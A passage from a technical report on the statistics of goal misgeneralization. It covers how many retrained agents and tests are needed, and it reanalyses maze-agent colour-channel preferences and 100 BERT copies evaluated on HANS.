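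If the agents within each type vary, more tests may not reveal a second peak. Two equally large, normally distributed groups with the same standard deviation form a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The dip test can miss even groups that are further apart. In one of Maechler's examples, two normal groups of 50 have means three standard deviations apart, and the result is usually not significant. A non-significant dip test is therefore weak evidence for a continuum.

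The test also needs more agents than some experiments have. CRAN's *Package {diptest}*, the manual for the same software, notes that the dip is always the same with three or fewer values, so no test is possible. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' follow-up with longer training used three seeds.

### Two peaks without two types

A single bell-shaped distribution of preferences can produce two peaks in the proxy rates when preferences are converted into probabilities, so two peaks do not prove that there are two types of agent.

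A network typically converts its scores for the possible actions into probabilities as the Boltzmann rule does for objects. With two actions, the difference between their scores is the log-odds, *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose that one choice decides the whole episode and that the layout has no influence. The proxy rate is then *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. Raising *x* from 0 to 1 raises *p* from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 3 to 4 only raises *p* from 95% to 98%. Agents with strong preferences can therefore differ considerably in *x* and still have nearly the same proxy rate.

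Let *x* be normally distributed across agents, with mean 0 and variance σ². The density of agents at rate *p* is proportional to

*e*^(−*x*²/(2σ²)) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) accounts for the crowding near 0 and 1. The logarithm of this density changes with *x* at a rate of

(2*p* − 1) − *x*/σ².

Near *x* = 0, 2*p* − 1 is approximately *x*/2, so the slope is approximately *x*(1/2 − 1/σ²). If σ² is below 2, the density falls on both sides of *p* = 0.5, and 0.5 is the only peak. If σ² is above 2, the density rises on both sides, and 0.5 is a valley between two peaks. If the average log-odds is not 0, a second peak appears only when the variance passes a threshold higher than 2.

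With a variance of 4, the peaks are at proxy rates of about 0.02 and 0.98, and each is almost twice as high as the valley. About 27% of agents have rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, while 16% have rates between 0.4 and 0.6. A histogram of these rates could easily be mistaken for two types with some agents in between. With enough agents, the dip test would correctly find two peaks, even though the underlying preferences form one continuous group.

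The effect is stronger if the program always takes the most probable action. In the simplified case above, each agent then goes to the proxy every time if its log-odds are positive and never if they are negative, so the population appears to split perfectly into two types.

If the layout matters too, the distribution of proxy rates across agents depends on how much. Let an agent's log-odds of pursuing the proxy on a level be the sum of its average preference and a layout effect, both normal with mean 0. If preferences vary across agents as much as layout effects vary across levels, the proxy rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If preferences vary more, the rates cluster near 0 and 1, and if they vary less, the rates form a single peak in the middle. Only the ratio of the two spreads matters, so tiny differences between agents can look like opposite goals if the layout effects are even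 smaller.

### Log-odds at the decision point

Proxy rates can exaggerate a split, so the action probabilities are also worth checking. Where the paths to the two objects separate, the tester records the agent's probability of stepping towards the proxy object and of stepping towards the intended one, and takes the logarithm of their ratio. Averaging this over many levels gives each agent a single number. Running each level again with the objects swapped helps cancel any general tendency to turn left or right.

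These averages contain no noise from sampled actions and rarely tie, so the dip test suits them better than observed proxy rates. In the example with a variance of 4, they would form a single bell curve centred on 0, while two real types would usually form two clusters. Zhao and colleagues took a similar precaution with language models. They checked for clusters in a continuous measure of error as well as in accuracy, because a pass/fail cutoff can create clusters by itself.

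The number of peaks depends on the scale, as the change from log-odds to proxy rates shows, but an empty gap between two groups remains on either scale. If half of the agents have log-odds below −1 and the other half have log-odds above 1, no agent has a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. A wide gap in a large sample of agents is therefore better evidence of types than two peaks with agents between them.

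If the network has no memory, the tester can instead use the log-odds of the exact probability of reaching the proxy object first, which accounts for agents that turn back. On either measure, agents with probabilities near 0 or 1 can form separate clusters even though they behave almost identically. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are 4.6 apart in log-odds, enough to form two clear clusters, but both groups of agents would go to the proxy on virtually every test.

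## How many agents, and how many tests of each, are needed?

Training an agent usually takes far more compute than testing it. Training only a few agents and testing each one thousands of times therefore saves compute and gives precise proxy rates for those agents, but it provides little information about what the next training run will produce. The right balance between agents and tests depends on whether the aim is to estimate the pooled rate, find the shape of the distribution or pick out a safe agent.

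### Why more tests cannot replace more agents

If each of *N* agents has *m* tests on its own randomly drawn levels, the variance of the pooled rate is

(between-agent variance + within-agent variance/*m*)/*N*.

Running more tests on each agent reduces only the within-agent part of the sampling error. With ten agents from population C, the standard error of the pooled rate is 15.5 percentage points with one test each, 6.6 with 50 and 6.3 with 1,000. More tests would not bring it below 6.3. Forty agents with 50 tests each would bring it down to 3.3, using 2,000 tests in total rather than the 10,000 needed to test ten agents 1,000 times each.

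*The FID Lottery* (2026) compares 25 image-generating networks trained with different seeds. It scores how closely generated images resemble real ones, calculating the score separately for ten sets of images from each network. The standard deviation was 0.438 between networks and 0.137 between sets of images from one network. Generating ten times as many images from one network would reduce the second figure to about 0.04 but leave the first unchanged.

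The formula changes when all agents play the same *m* levels. Some levels make every agent more likely to go to the proxy, and training more agents doesn't average this out. Let *L* be the variance, across levels, of the average agent's chance of going to the proxy. The variance of the pooled rate is then

between-agent variance/*N* + (within-agent variance − *L*)/(*Nm*) + *L*/*m*.

Suppose *L* is 0.10 in population C, which is half of the within-agent variance. With 100 agents and 50 levels, the standard error is 4.9 points if the agents share levels and 2.1 if they don't. With a million agents sharing 50 levels, it would still be 4.5. With 100 agents sharing 1,000 levels, it would be 2.2.

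The last term matters only for claims about new levels. It cancels when a tester compares agents, or training procedures, on the same levels. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find a red ball in a small grid, one with memory and one without on each of 30 seeds, and tested them all on the same 64 maps. Estimating the gap in success rate between the two kinds of agent to within 5 percentage points would take 21 seeds for those 64 maps, but 178 for maps in general. No number of seeds would be enough to estimate the success rate of the agents without memory that precisely for maps in general, because the variation between maps alone gives a margin of error of about 7 points.

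### The cheapest number of tests

Let training one agent cost *T* and one test cost *t*. A budget *S* then pays for *N* = *S*/(*T* + *mt*) agents. Writing *b* for the between-agent variance and *w* for the within-agent variance, and assuming separate levels for each agent, the variance of the pooled rate is

(*b* + *w*/*m*)(*T* + *mt*)/*S* = (*bT* + *wt* + *bmt* + *wT*/*m*)/*S*.

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on *m*. One grows with *m* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

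*m* = √((*T*/*t*) × (*w*/*b*)).

If training an agent costs as much as 10,000 tests, the best *m* is 100 × √(0.056/0.184) ≈ 55 in population B and 100 × √(0.20/0.04) ≈ 224 in C. In A, *b* is zero, so the formula has no finite answer, and the best choice would be to test one agent as often as possible. But the tester can't know in advance that *b* is zero, and would need several agents to find out.

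The exact number of tests per agent, *m*, matters little within a wide range. In C, any *m* between 50 and 1,000 gives a variance within 6% of the minimum for the same budget. With only one test per agent, the variance would be almost six times as large.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained each agent for 10 million steps, which took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor. A typical test takes only 4 steps. If every step uses the same amount of compute, training an agent uses 2.5 million times as much as testing it once, and the best *m* is about 870 for B and 3,500 for C. Their 1,000 test levels were therefore not excessive.

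*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) covers the opposite extreme, where the units are versions of a programming task and running an agent on a new version takes no more resources than repeating an old one. The paper proves that running each version once is the best way to estimate the mean. Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. According to *Optimal study designs for cluster randomised trials*, there are often too many possible designs to list, so researchers use algorithms to find good ones.

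### Classifying agents and comparing distributions

How accurately a tester can classify an agent depends on how many times that agent was tested, regardless of how many other agents there are. In population B, five tests classify an agent correctly more than 99% of the time. In population D, where the types have proxy rates of 0.40 and 0.80, reaching 99% takes about 30 tests. Measuring one agent's proxy rate to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 tests.

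A tester can sometimes learn about a population without learning much about any of its members. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) uses the example of many coins, each flipped twice, where heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each come up about a quarter of the time. The average chance of heads is then 1/2 and the average of its square is 1/4, so the variance is zero and the coins must all be fair. But the observed rate of heads for each coin is 0%, 50% or 100%.

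Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, worked out how accurately the distribution of rates can be estimated from *m* tests of each of *N* agents. They measured the error as the average distance the rates would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. If the tester uses the observed rates, one part of the error shrinks like 1/√*m* and another like 1/√*N*, so adding agents can't remove the first part. Choosing the distribution that makes the counts most probable does better. But for any method and any number of agents, some populations leave an expected error of more than 1/(4*m*), which is 0.05 with five tests per agent and 0.005 with 50.

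Populations B and C are easy to tell apart. With ten tests per agent, about 59% of agents in C would make between three and seven proxy choices, compared with 2% in B. Suppose a tester trains four agents and concludes that the population is B if none of them falls in this range. The tester would correctly identify B 92% of the time and mistake C for B less than 3% of the time.

But this mostly detects the difference in variance. In 16% of samples from B, all four agents belong to the same type, so the tester would see firm preferences but no sign of two types. Telling C from D is a fairer test of whether a tester can find types, because C and D have the same mean and variance. The table shows how many agents a tester needs for an 80% chance of recognising D, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking C for D.

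| Tests per agent | Agents needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1,100 | 5,500 |
| 10 | about 115 | 1,150 |
| 50 | about 10 | 500 |

With 50 tests per agent, a simple rule is to conclude that the population is D if at least eight of ten agents each make 15 to 24 or 37 to 44 proxy choices. About 84% of agents in D fall in these ranges, compared with 45% in C.

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the tester knows exactly what C and D look like and only has to choose between them. A tester who has to estimate the rates and shares needs more agents, and can find out how many by simulating data from each population, fitting both models and counting how often the right one is chosen. In *BifurcatoR*, Madaj, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide software for this kind of simulation, but for continuous measurements rather than counts. They found that tests based on mixture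 models usually detected two peaks better than the alternatives. The bimodality coefficient, which combines a distribution's skewness and kurtosis, sometimes did about as well when the data followed a beta distribution.

*Good things peak in pairs* recommends using the bimodality coefficient alongside the dip test, since neither is fully reliable. False positives also become rarer with more agents. In simulations from *The Bimodality Index*, samples of 200 or more measurements from a single bell curve almost never looked like two groups.

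In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) show how hard it is to find two peaks in the results with few training runs. They retrained a model that operates websites, and on the hardest task each run seemed to either succeed or fail. The dip test gave a p-value of 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten. They treat the second result as evidence of two peaks, but it is above the usual 0.05 threshold and comes from a single task.

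Turning each agent's results into a yes-or-no label also wastes information. Reveron-Fonseca examined a common rule that labels a task as learned once success on the validation maps passes a threshold twice in a row. When he replayed the saved agents with new random draws, the label changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 93 seeds with these labels, but 11 with the final success rates.

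### What three or five seeds can miss

In a population with a 60/40 split between two types, three agents all belong to the same type with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%. The probability is 9% for five agents and 0.6% for ten. A small sample from a continuum can also mislead, since three agents from population C all lean towards the same goal 36% of the time.

Rare types are easier to miss. If 10% of agents belong to a type, a sample of five agents will include none of them 59% of the time. A tester needs 29 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing such a type at least once, and about 1,500 for a type that appears once in 500 training runs. The number of agents needed is roughly three divided by the type's share of the population.

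Testing only a few agents also gives a poor estimate of the between-agent variance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes three seeds as the minimum for separating the sources of variance, and warns that the estimated share from each source is then imprecise. If the agents' rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three agents, and from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate with 20.

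Comparing only a few agents can also make identical training procedures appear to differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs that differed only in their seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). The p-value may be too small, because the test compared whole training curves and successive points on a curve aren't independent.

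*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds with a power calculation, which gives the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, each procedure needs about 15.7σ²/Δ² seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the same formula for language models trained with reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per procedure, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99.

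Goal preferences can vary far more than this. Suppose a developer wants to detect a 10-point change in the pooled rate and gives each agent 50 tests on its own levels. The developer would need about 8 agents per procedure if they resemble A, 70 if they resemble C and 290 if they resemble B. A comparison with five seeds would be almost useless for agents like C or B unless the new procedure changed the pooled rate by a large amount.

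### Screening for a safe agent

The first section described a developer who keeps only the agents that choose the intended goal in all ten of their tests. The chance of passing is 0.4¹⁰ in population A and about 0.4 × 0.925¹⁰ in B, where almost every agent that passes belongs to the type with the lower proxy rate. In C, the chance of passing *m* tests is 24/((*m* + 2)(*m* + 3)(*m* + 4)), and the agents that pass have an average proxy rate of 3/(5 + *m*). To find one agent that passes ten tests, the developer would have to train an average of about 9,500 agents in A, 5 or 6 in B and 91 in C. The chance that this agent chooses the proxy the next time would still be 60% in A, about 7.5% in B and 20% in C.

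A stricter test doesn't help much. In B, the risk stays at 7.5% however many tests the agent passes, because even the better type chooses the proxy that often. In C, passing 55 tests in a row would lower the risk to 5%, but only about one agent in 8,000 would pass.

Since tests take little compute, measuring every agent accurately is better than eliminating agents at their first mistake. With 100 agents from C and ten tests each, about one agent would pass, and its proxy rate would be 20% on average. With 1,000 tests each, the developer could pick the agent with the lowest proxy rate, typically about 12%. That agent's measured rate will be slightly too low, because the developer chose it for its low rate, so it needs another test on new levels. These figures assume that the agent will face the same kind of levels in use as in testing.

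### A recommended design

A maze experiment on the scale of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's could train 100 agents in about 67 hours on one graphics processor. That would give a 95% chance of including at least one agent of any type that makes up 3% or more of the population. The steps would be:

1. **Fix the plan before training.** The plan lists the seeds, the levels, the rule for excluding agents that can't navigate, and the statistical tests. Reveron-Fonseca wrote down every run before its results existed and generated the seeds by a stated rule, so he couldn't quietly replace an inconvenient run. He added some comparisons later and labelled them exploratory.
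2. **Vary everything that would change if someone retrained the agent.** In Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, drawing new training data accounted for 48% of the variance, while the training seed accounted for at most 10%. In the mazes the seed also determines the training levels, so changing it covers both.
3. **Test every agent on the same 1,000 levels.** This crossed design makes the agents directly comparable, and the large number of levels keeps the last term of the shared-level formula small. Running each maze with the objects swapped as well removes differences in distance.
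4. **Repeat about 100 of the levels with new random draws.** The repeats show how much of each agent's variation comes from sampled actions. They do little to reduce the number of agents needed. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, three evaluations instead of one lowered the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36.
5. **Retest every agent on new levels.** Reveron-Fonseca set aside 64 maps with layouts that appeared nowhere else in the study, and opened them only after he had fixed the analysis. For goal preferences, a few hundred new levels would show whether the differences between agents persist and whether the best agent is as good as it looked.
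6. **Publish the counts for each agent.** For every agent, the file should give the number of episodes that ended at the proxy object, at the intended object and at neither, along with the median episode length. Outcomes for each episode, which Reveron-Fonseca released, are better still, because other researchers can then separate the effects of agents, levels and sampling for themselves.

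## What did retraining a maze agent hundreds of times show?

In 2023, Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran an experiment close to this design. They trained more than 1,000 agents in their simplified 5 × 5 mazes and tested them in over 10 million episodes. At 40 minutes per agent, the training would take about four weeks on one graphics processor. They estimated that one run took about 40 hours in the original mazes, so training as many agents there would take more than four years.

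| Object in training | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |

The agents in each group differed only in their seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. The results therefore can't show whether the weights or the levels made agents differ. Every agent played the same 1,000 levels in each kind of choice test.

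### The same agents with three different lines

The first agent trained on the yellow line reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of episodes. A rate of 80% counts as full preference because agents sometimes touch an object by accident. The agent in the original experiment behaved similarly, taking the yellow gem 89% of the time. The new agent alone would have suggested that the training procedure produces agents that choose objects by colour.

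Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 of these agents on textured backgrounds. Most strongly preferred the gem too, but several had no preference for either object, even though they navigated well.

When the same 100 agents had to choose between the gem and a green line, many now preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most navigated as well as before. For example, Agent-3016, named after its seed, went for the line and Agent-3472 for the gem, and both were fully capable. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem again, but some navigated much worse.

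If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, all three tests offer a choice between the intended goal and the proxy, but a researcher who ran only the red or only the blue test would have concluded that nearly every agent had learned the proxy. An agent's proxy rate therefore depends on which object represents the intended goal, and agents that behave alike in one test may still have learned different things.

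### Could chance explain the spread?

Over 1,000 independent tests, an agent's observed share would vary by chance with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points. If 100 agents had the same underlying rate, their highest and lowest shares would typically be about 8 points apart. Chance should produce even less spread here because the agents were tested on the same levels. But an agent with a full preference and one with no preference are about 30 points apart, and two agents with opposite preferences are about 60 points apart.

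Ramanauskas and Şimşek show the agents' shares as dots on scatter plots and don't report a standard deviation or a test for equal rates. The differences are still large enough to be clear in the red-line test, where most of the agents strongly preferred the gem. If 5 of the 100 agents had a raw share of 0.5 and the other 95 had a share of 0.8, the chi-square statistic would be around 2,500, compared with about 99 for agents with equal rates. After correction for accidents, the proxy rates would be 0.5 and 1, and the intraclass correlation would be 0.49, so about half of the variance in single choices would lie between agents, even though 95 of them behaved alike.

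The agents near 50% also show variation within an agent, since a proxy rate of 0.5 gives the largest possible within-agent variance, 0.25. Poor navigation can't explain that rate, because these agents reached an object about as quickly as the others. Neither account fits this experiment on its own, because retraining changed which goal an agent preferred and some of the resulting agents had no fixed preference.

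### What the agents could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives an image, which is as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, called the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so no single channel represents yellow. The network can find a yellow line by its high values in the red channel or the green one, or, on a textured background, by its low values in the blue channel. Each method works in training, so the reward doesn't determine which one an agent learns.

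No agent preferred a blue line to the gem, which may be because blue has the opposite value to the yellow line's in all three color channels.

To simplify matters, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where a yellow line appears only in the red and green channels. The table shows what an agent could see in three of the tests if it relied on only one channel.

| Channel used | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
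|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both | Gem only | Red line only |
| Green | Gem only | Both | Green line only |

On textured backgrounds, the agents had split over the green line but mostly not over the red one. The two tests gave much more similar results on black backgrounds, which supports the researchers' suspicion that the difference came from the game's background textures, whose colours are spread unevenly across the red, green and blue channels. The difference also disappeared on a grey background, where a line shows up in all three channels, although the agents navigated considerably worse there.

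An agent that relies on the red channel can see the gem but not a green line, which easily explains why it would choose the gem. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also suggest that agents relying on the green channel prefer the line, which is harder to explain. On a black background, both objects are equally bright in that channel, so colour would give such an agent no reason to choose either one. If it reliably goes to the line, it must be using another cue, and the most obvious one is shape.

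So shape may matter more than they acknowledge. They attribute the apparent preference for shape to the arbitrary choice of channel, but the channel may only determine which objects an agent can see. When an agent can see both objects, it may choose between them by shape.

### Does one test predict another?

If the account is right, an agent's choice in one test should help predict its choice in another. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it should prefer a green line to a red line in one test and the yellow gem to a red line in the other.

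Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with a linear regression on the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. Each agent's preference for the green line over the red line predicted its preference for the gem over the red line, with an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of 0.75). With 100 agents, the 95% interval for R² is roughly 0.42 to 0.68.

This is better evidence of a stable preference than a high score in one test. If an agent reaches the gem before the red line 80% of the time, it will probably do the same on new levels of the same kind. But it might be going to anything yellow, unable to see red, or avoiding red lines as if they were walls. These explanations predict different choices when the objects change. Comparing two halves of the red-line test can't show which explanation is right, because the agent would score about the same in both halves under all three.

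Agent-1278 and Agent-410, both trained on a white line, very strongly preferred blue lines, but a second test revealed a difference between them. When they had to choose between a red line and a green one, Agent-1278 could no longer navigate properly, while Agent-410 still could. Agent-1278 probably relied almost entirely on the blue channel, while Agent-410 could also use the others.

A weakness of the regression is that both tests include the red line, so an agent that had trouble with red lines for any reason would tend to choose the other object both times. A more telling check would correlate each agent's preference for the red line over the gem with its preference for the green line over the gem. If some agents like lines more than others do, the correlation should be positive. If the choice depends on the channels, it should be negative, because an agent that can see the line in one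 test can't see it in the other. The paper doesn't report this correlation, but it would be easy to calculate from the public data.

Sampling error accounts for very little of the 44% of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. If the agents' shares had a standard deviation of 15 points in each test, sampling error would lower R² only from 1 to about 0.98. Part of the rest may come from fitting a straight line to shares that level off near 20% and 80%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship and suspect that something else also contributes.

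### Agents that don't fit

Agent-8894 is the clearest exception. It preferred the green line to the red one, which suggests that it relied on the green channel. It should then have had trouble seeing the red line and chosen the yellow gem over it, but it preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent responded to both shape and colour, and that the shape of a line mattered more to it than the colour green. If so, this agent came closer than most to the goal of seeking lines. (The main text and the appendix place its dot in opposite corners of the regression plot, but they give the same order of preference.)

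Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents with a red line on a black background. They expected no goal misgeneralization, because the agents could find the line only in the red channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this.

Some of the agents may have been avoiding green. The yellow line and the red gem are equally bright in the red channel, so they differ only in shape and in the yellow line's green content. An agent that had learned to look for lines would choose the yellow line, while an agent that treated green as an obstacle would choose the gem. Some agents in this group did seem to avoid green and blue lines in other tests. Brown and Young saw a related effect, which they call feature confusion, where training an agent on one feature changed how much it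 valued another. If avoidance explains the split, the agents that chose the red gem should be the ones that most avoided green lines. Researchers could check this in the public data.

Avoidance wouldn't explain the behavior of Agent-1983, which also trained on the red line. It competently went to a blue line rather than a green one and slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, although it had never earned a reward for reaching anything blue.

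It is also unclear whether colour matters as much to other maze agents. Brown and Young found that shape had a stronger influence in their mazes, and linked this to a known bias of convolutional networks, the usual kind for processing images. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a convolutional network too. The two studies differed in the details of the network, the mazes and the objects' appearance, any of which might explain the different results.

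### Two types, three types or a continuum

Distinct types of agent seem most likely to show up in the test with a red and a green line on a black background, since roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each line. If every agent relied on one channel, the raw shares would cluster around 20% and 80%, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points in each cluster.

However, many agents had no strong preference. An agent with a share of 50% is more than 20 standard deviations from either cluster, so a mixture of two fixed rates can't describe this population. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents in between had learned to use both channels. These agents could form a third type, or each agent could rely on the two channels in its own proportions, which would produce a continuum. There could also be two broad types with wide variation within each.

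The paper doesn't fit a mixture model or test for separate peaks, and no published reanalysis appears to do so. The data should be sufficient for this, with 100 agents each tested 1,000 times. Two peaks in the shares would not be enough to establish types, but the trained agents are also public, so a researcher could look for a gap in their log-odds as well.

The agents trained on a white line could vary in more ways, because white appears in all three color channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave each of the 512 agents 11 kinds of choice test and recorded its preference and mean episode length in each, for a total of 22 numbers per agent. They used clustering tools to look for outliers in these numbers, but they don't report that the agents fell into types.

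Color channels seem to explain some of the outliers. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 were trained on a white line but did not prefer it to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so these two agents had apparently learned to ignore blue. Other outliers are more puzzling. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but was strongly attracted to purple lines. Agent-9510 could usually find its way around but lost much of this ability when the maze contained two white lines. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

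These oddities are unlikely to be measurement errors, since each score comes from 1,000 levels. But a behavior that appears in one agent out of 512 could have a true frequency anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some agents that were unique on at least one.

Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. This circular pattern is probably due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it almost certainly a statistical artefact because the preferences were so weak. An agent indifferent between all three colours would produce such a pattern about one time in four.

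It is therefore hard to tell from a single test whether the agents form types. They seem to differ in which channels they use, whether they respond to shape and what they avoid, and a proxy rate reduces all of this to one number. A much better test would take 100 agents that differ only in their seeds and use the 276 pairs of objects that Brown and Young used.

### Layout or sampled actions

It is also unclear why the agents near 50% sometimes went to one object and sometimes to the other, because the experiment did not run the same levels repeatedly. If an agent sees two objects as equally bright and ignores their shape, it might simply go to the nearer one, so the layout would determine its choice. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, describes something similar in another simple environment. The agents there generally pursued a mixture of goals,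 often for no apparent reason, and the paper suggests that subtle features of the environment determined which goal they pursued.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't say in the paper whether the test program sampled the agents' actions or always took the most probable one. The latter could have exaggerated the differences between agents. The results would still be evidence that retraining matters, because agents with identical action probabilities would not end up 30 points apart under either method.

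The mazes are also very simple, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that they may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. Real images rarely contain pure red or pure green, so an agent that learns from them has less chance to rely on a single colour channel. The researchers expect more complex agents to show a real preference between colour and shape. If they are right, the explanation for why these maze agents differ may not apply elsewhere.

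Studying the question about sampling would not require new training, although studying more realistic environments would. A researcher could run each of the 100 public agents from one group ten times on each of 100 test levels, with sampled actions. At about 4 steps per episode, this would take around 400,000 steps, or 4% of the steps used to train one agent.

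## What have other sets of retrained networks shown?

Researchers have also retrained many language models and text classifiers. These studies measure which rule or skill a network learned rather than which goal it pursues, but the statistical question is the same. If two rules fit the training data, the share of test items on which a network follows the unintended rule corresponds to the proxy rate. Like Jordan's image classifiers, a text classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so none of the variation in its answers comes from sampling.

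### A hundred copies of BERT

One set of 100 copies of BERT, an outdated language model that Google released in 2018, is still useful because two research groups have studied it in different ways. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained each copy to judge whether one sentence implies another, using a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new MNLI pairs, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

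McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A copy that relies on it will conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Jordan's image classifiers also differed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but their accuracy varied far less than that of McCoy's copies.

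Luck in the choice of sentences can't explain such a range. Even if 100 equally good copies had each been tested on a different set of only 100 pairs, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 25 points apart. But the copies varied little on 25 of the 30 subcategories in HANS. The swapped sentences belong to the other five, which all contain pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The copies' overall accuracy on these five ranged from 6% to 54%.

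In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) later sorted the same 100 copies into two groups by comparing their weights. The table gives each group's accuracy on the five variable subcategories.

| Group | Copies | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 30.1% | 11.0 points |
| Smaller | 12 | 9.6% | 3.3 points |

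These figures imply an overall average of about 28% and a standard deviation of about 12 points. Around 70% of the variance between copies lies within the larger group, so most of the spread is continuous, with a small cluster at the lower end. The best copy in the smaller group scored about 16%. If the larger group's scores follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its copies would also score below 16%. A histogram with bars two points wide would then have about four copies per bar near 10% and three near 15%, a dip too small to notice. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would therefore have little reason to suspect two types.

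The spread is also smaller than the range suggests. The intraclass correlation, the measure used for the maze agents, is about 0.08, half that of population C. Differences between sentences, rather than between copies, account for more than 90% of the variance in single answers.

An earlier experiment came closer to producing two types. In 2018, McCoy, Linzen and Robert Frank trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule, which is correct in English, moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For example, the correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

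The researchers trained 100 networks of each of six designs. According to McCoy and colleagues' summary, some designs almost always led to the same rule, while with other designs some networks strongly preferred one rule and others strongly preferred its rival. The training data may explain part of the contrast with BERT. The 2018 examples left exactly two candidate rules and no evidence for choosing between them, while natural text like MNLI contains many partial cues, which copies can combine in different proportions.

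McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a network reaches. All 100 copies started from the same BERT weights, so they expected even more variation if BERT's original training were also repeated.

### Straight lines between networks

A network's weights are a long list of numbers, so averaging two networks number by number produces a third. If *A* and *B* are the two lists, the networks on the straight line between them have weights

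α*A* + (1 − α)*B*, with α between 0 and 1.

The loss measures how far a network's predictions are from the correct answers. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss doesn't rise anywhere along the straight line between their weights. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. If the loss is pictured as the height of a landscape, connected networks lie in the same valley, and a barrier is a ridge between two valleys.

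A common measure of the barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the line exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends. This measure can miss a rise between two dips. Suppose the loss at five points along the line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The measured barrier is zero because no point is higher than the ends, even though the loss rises in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore looked for the largest barrier between any two points on the line, which they call the convexity gap. In this example it is 0.08, the rise from either dip to the middle point.

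They calculated the gap for every pair of the 100 BERT copies on ordinary MNLI sentences, then used a clustering program to sort the copies into the two groups based on these gaps. The copies that did best on the word-overlap test were connected to each other, and so were the copies that did worst, but barriers separated the best from the worst.

The clustering adds information beyond the accuracy scores because it didn't use HANS. It used sentences that all the copies handle about equally well, yet the resulting groups predict how the copies behave on HANS. Clustering with only the training data gave a similar result, so a tester could look for such groups before knowing which choice test would reveal them.

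The two groups also seem to process sentences differently. Another HANS shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Copies in the smaller group tended to do better on these pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group recognises sentence structure and sometimes misuses it, while the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, which would make it less likely to be misled by clauses.

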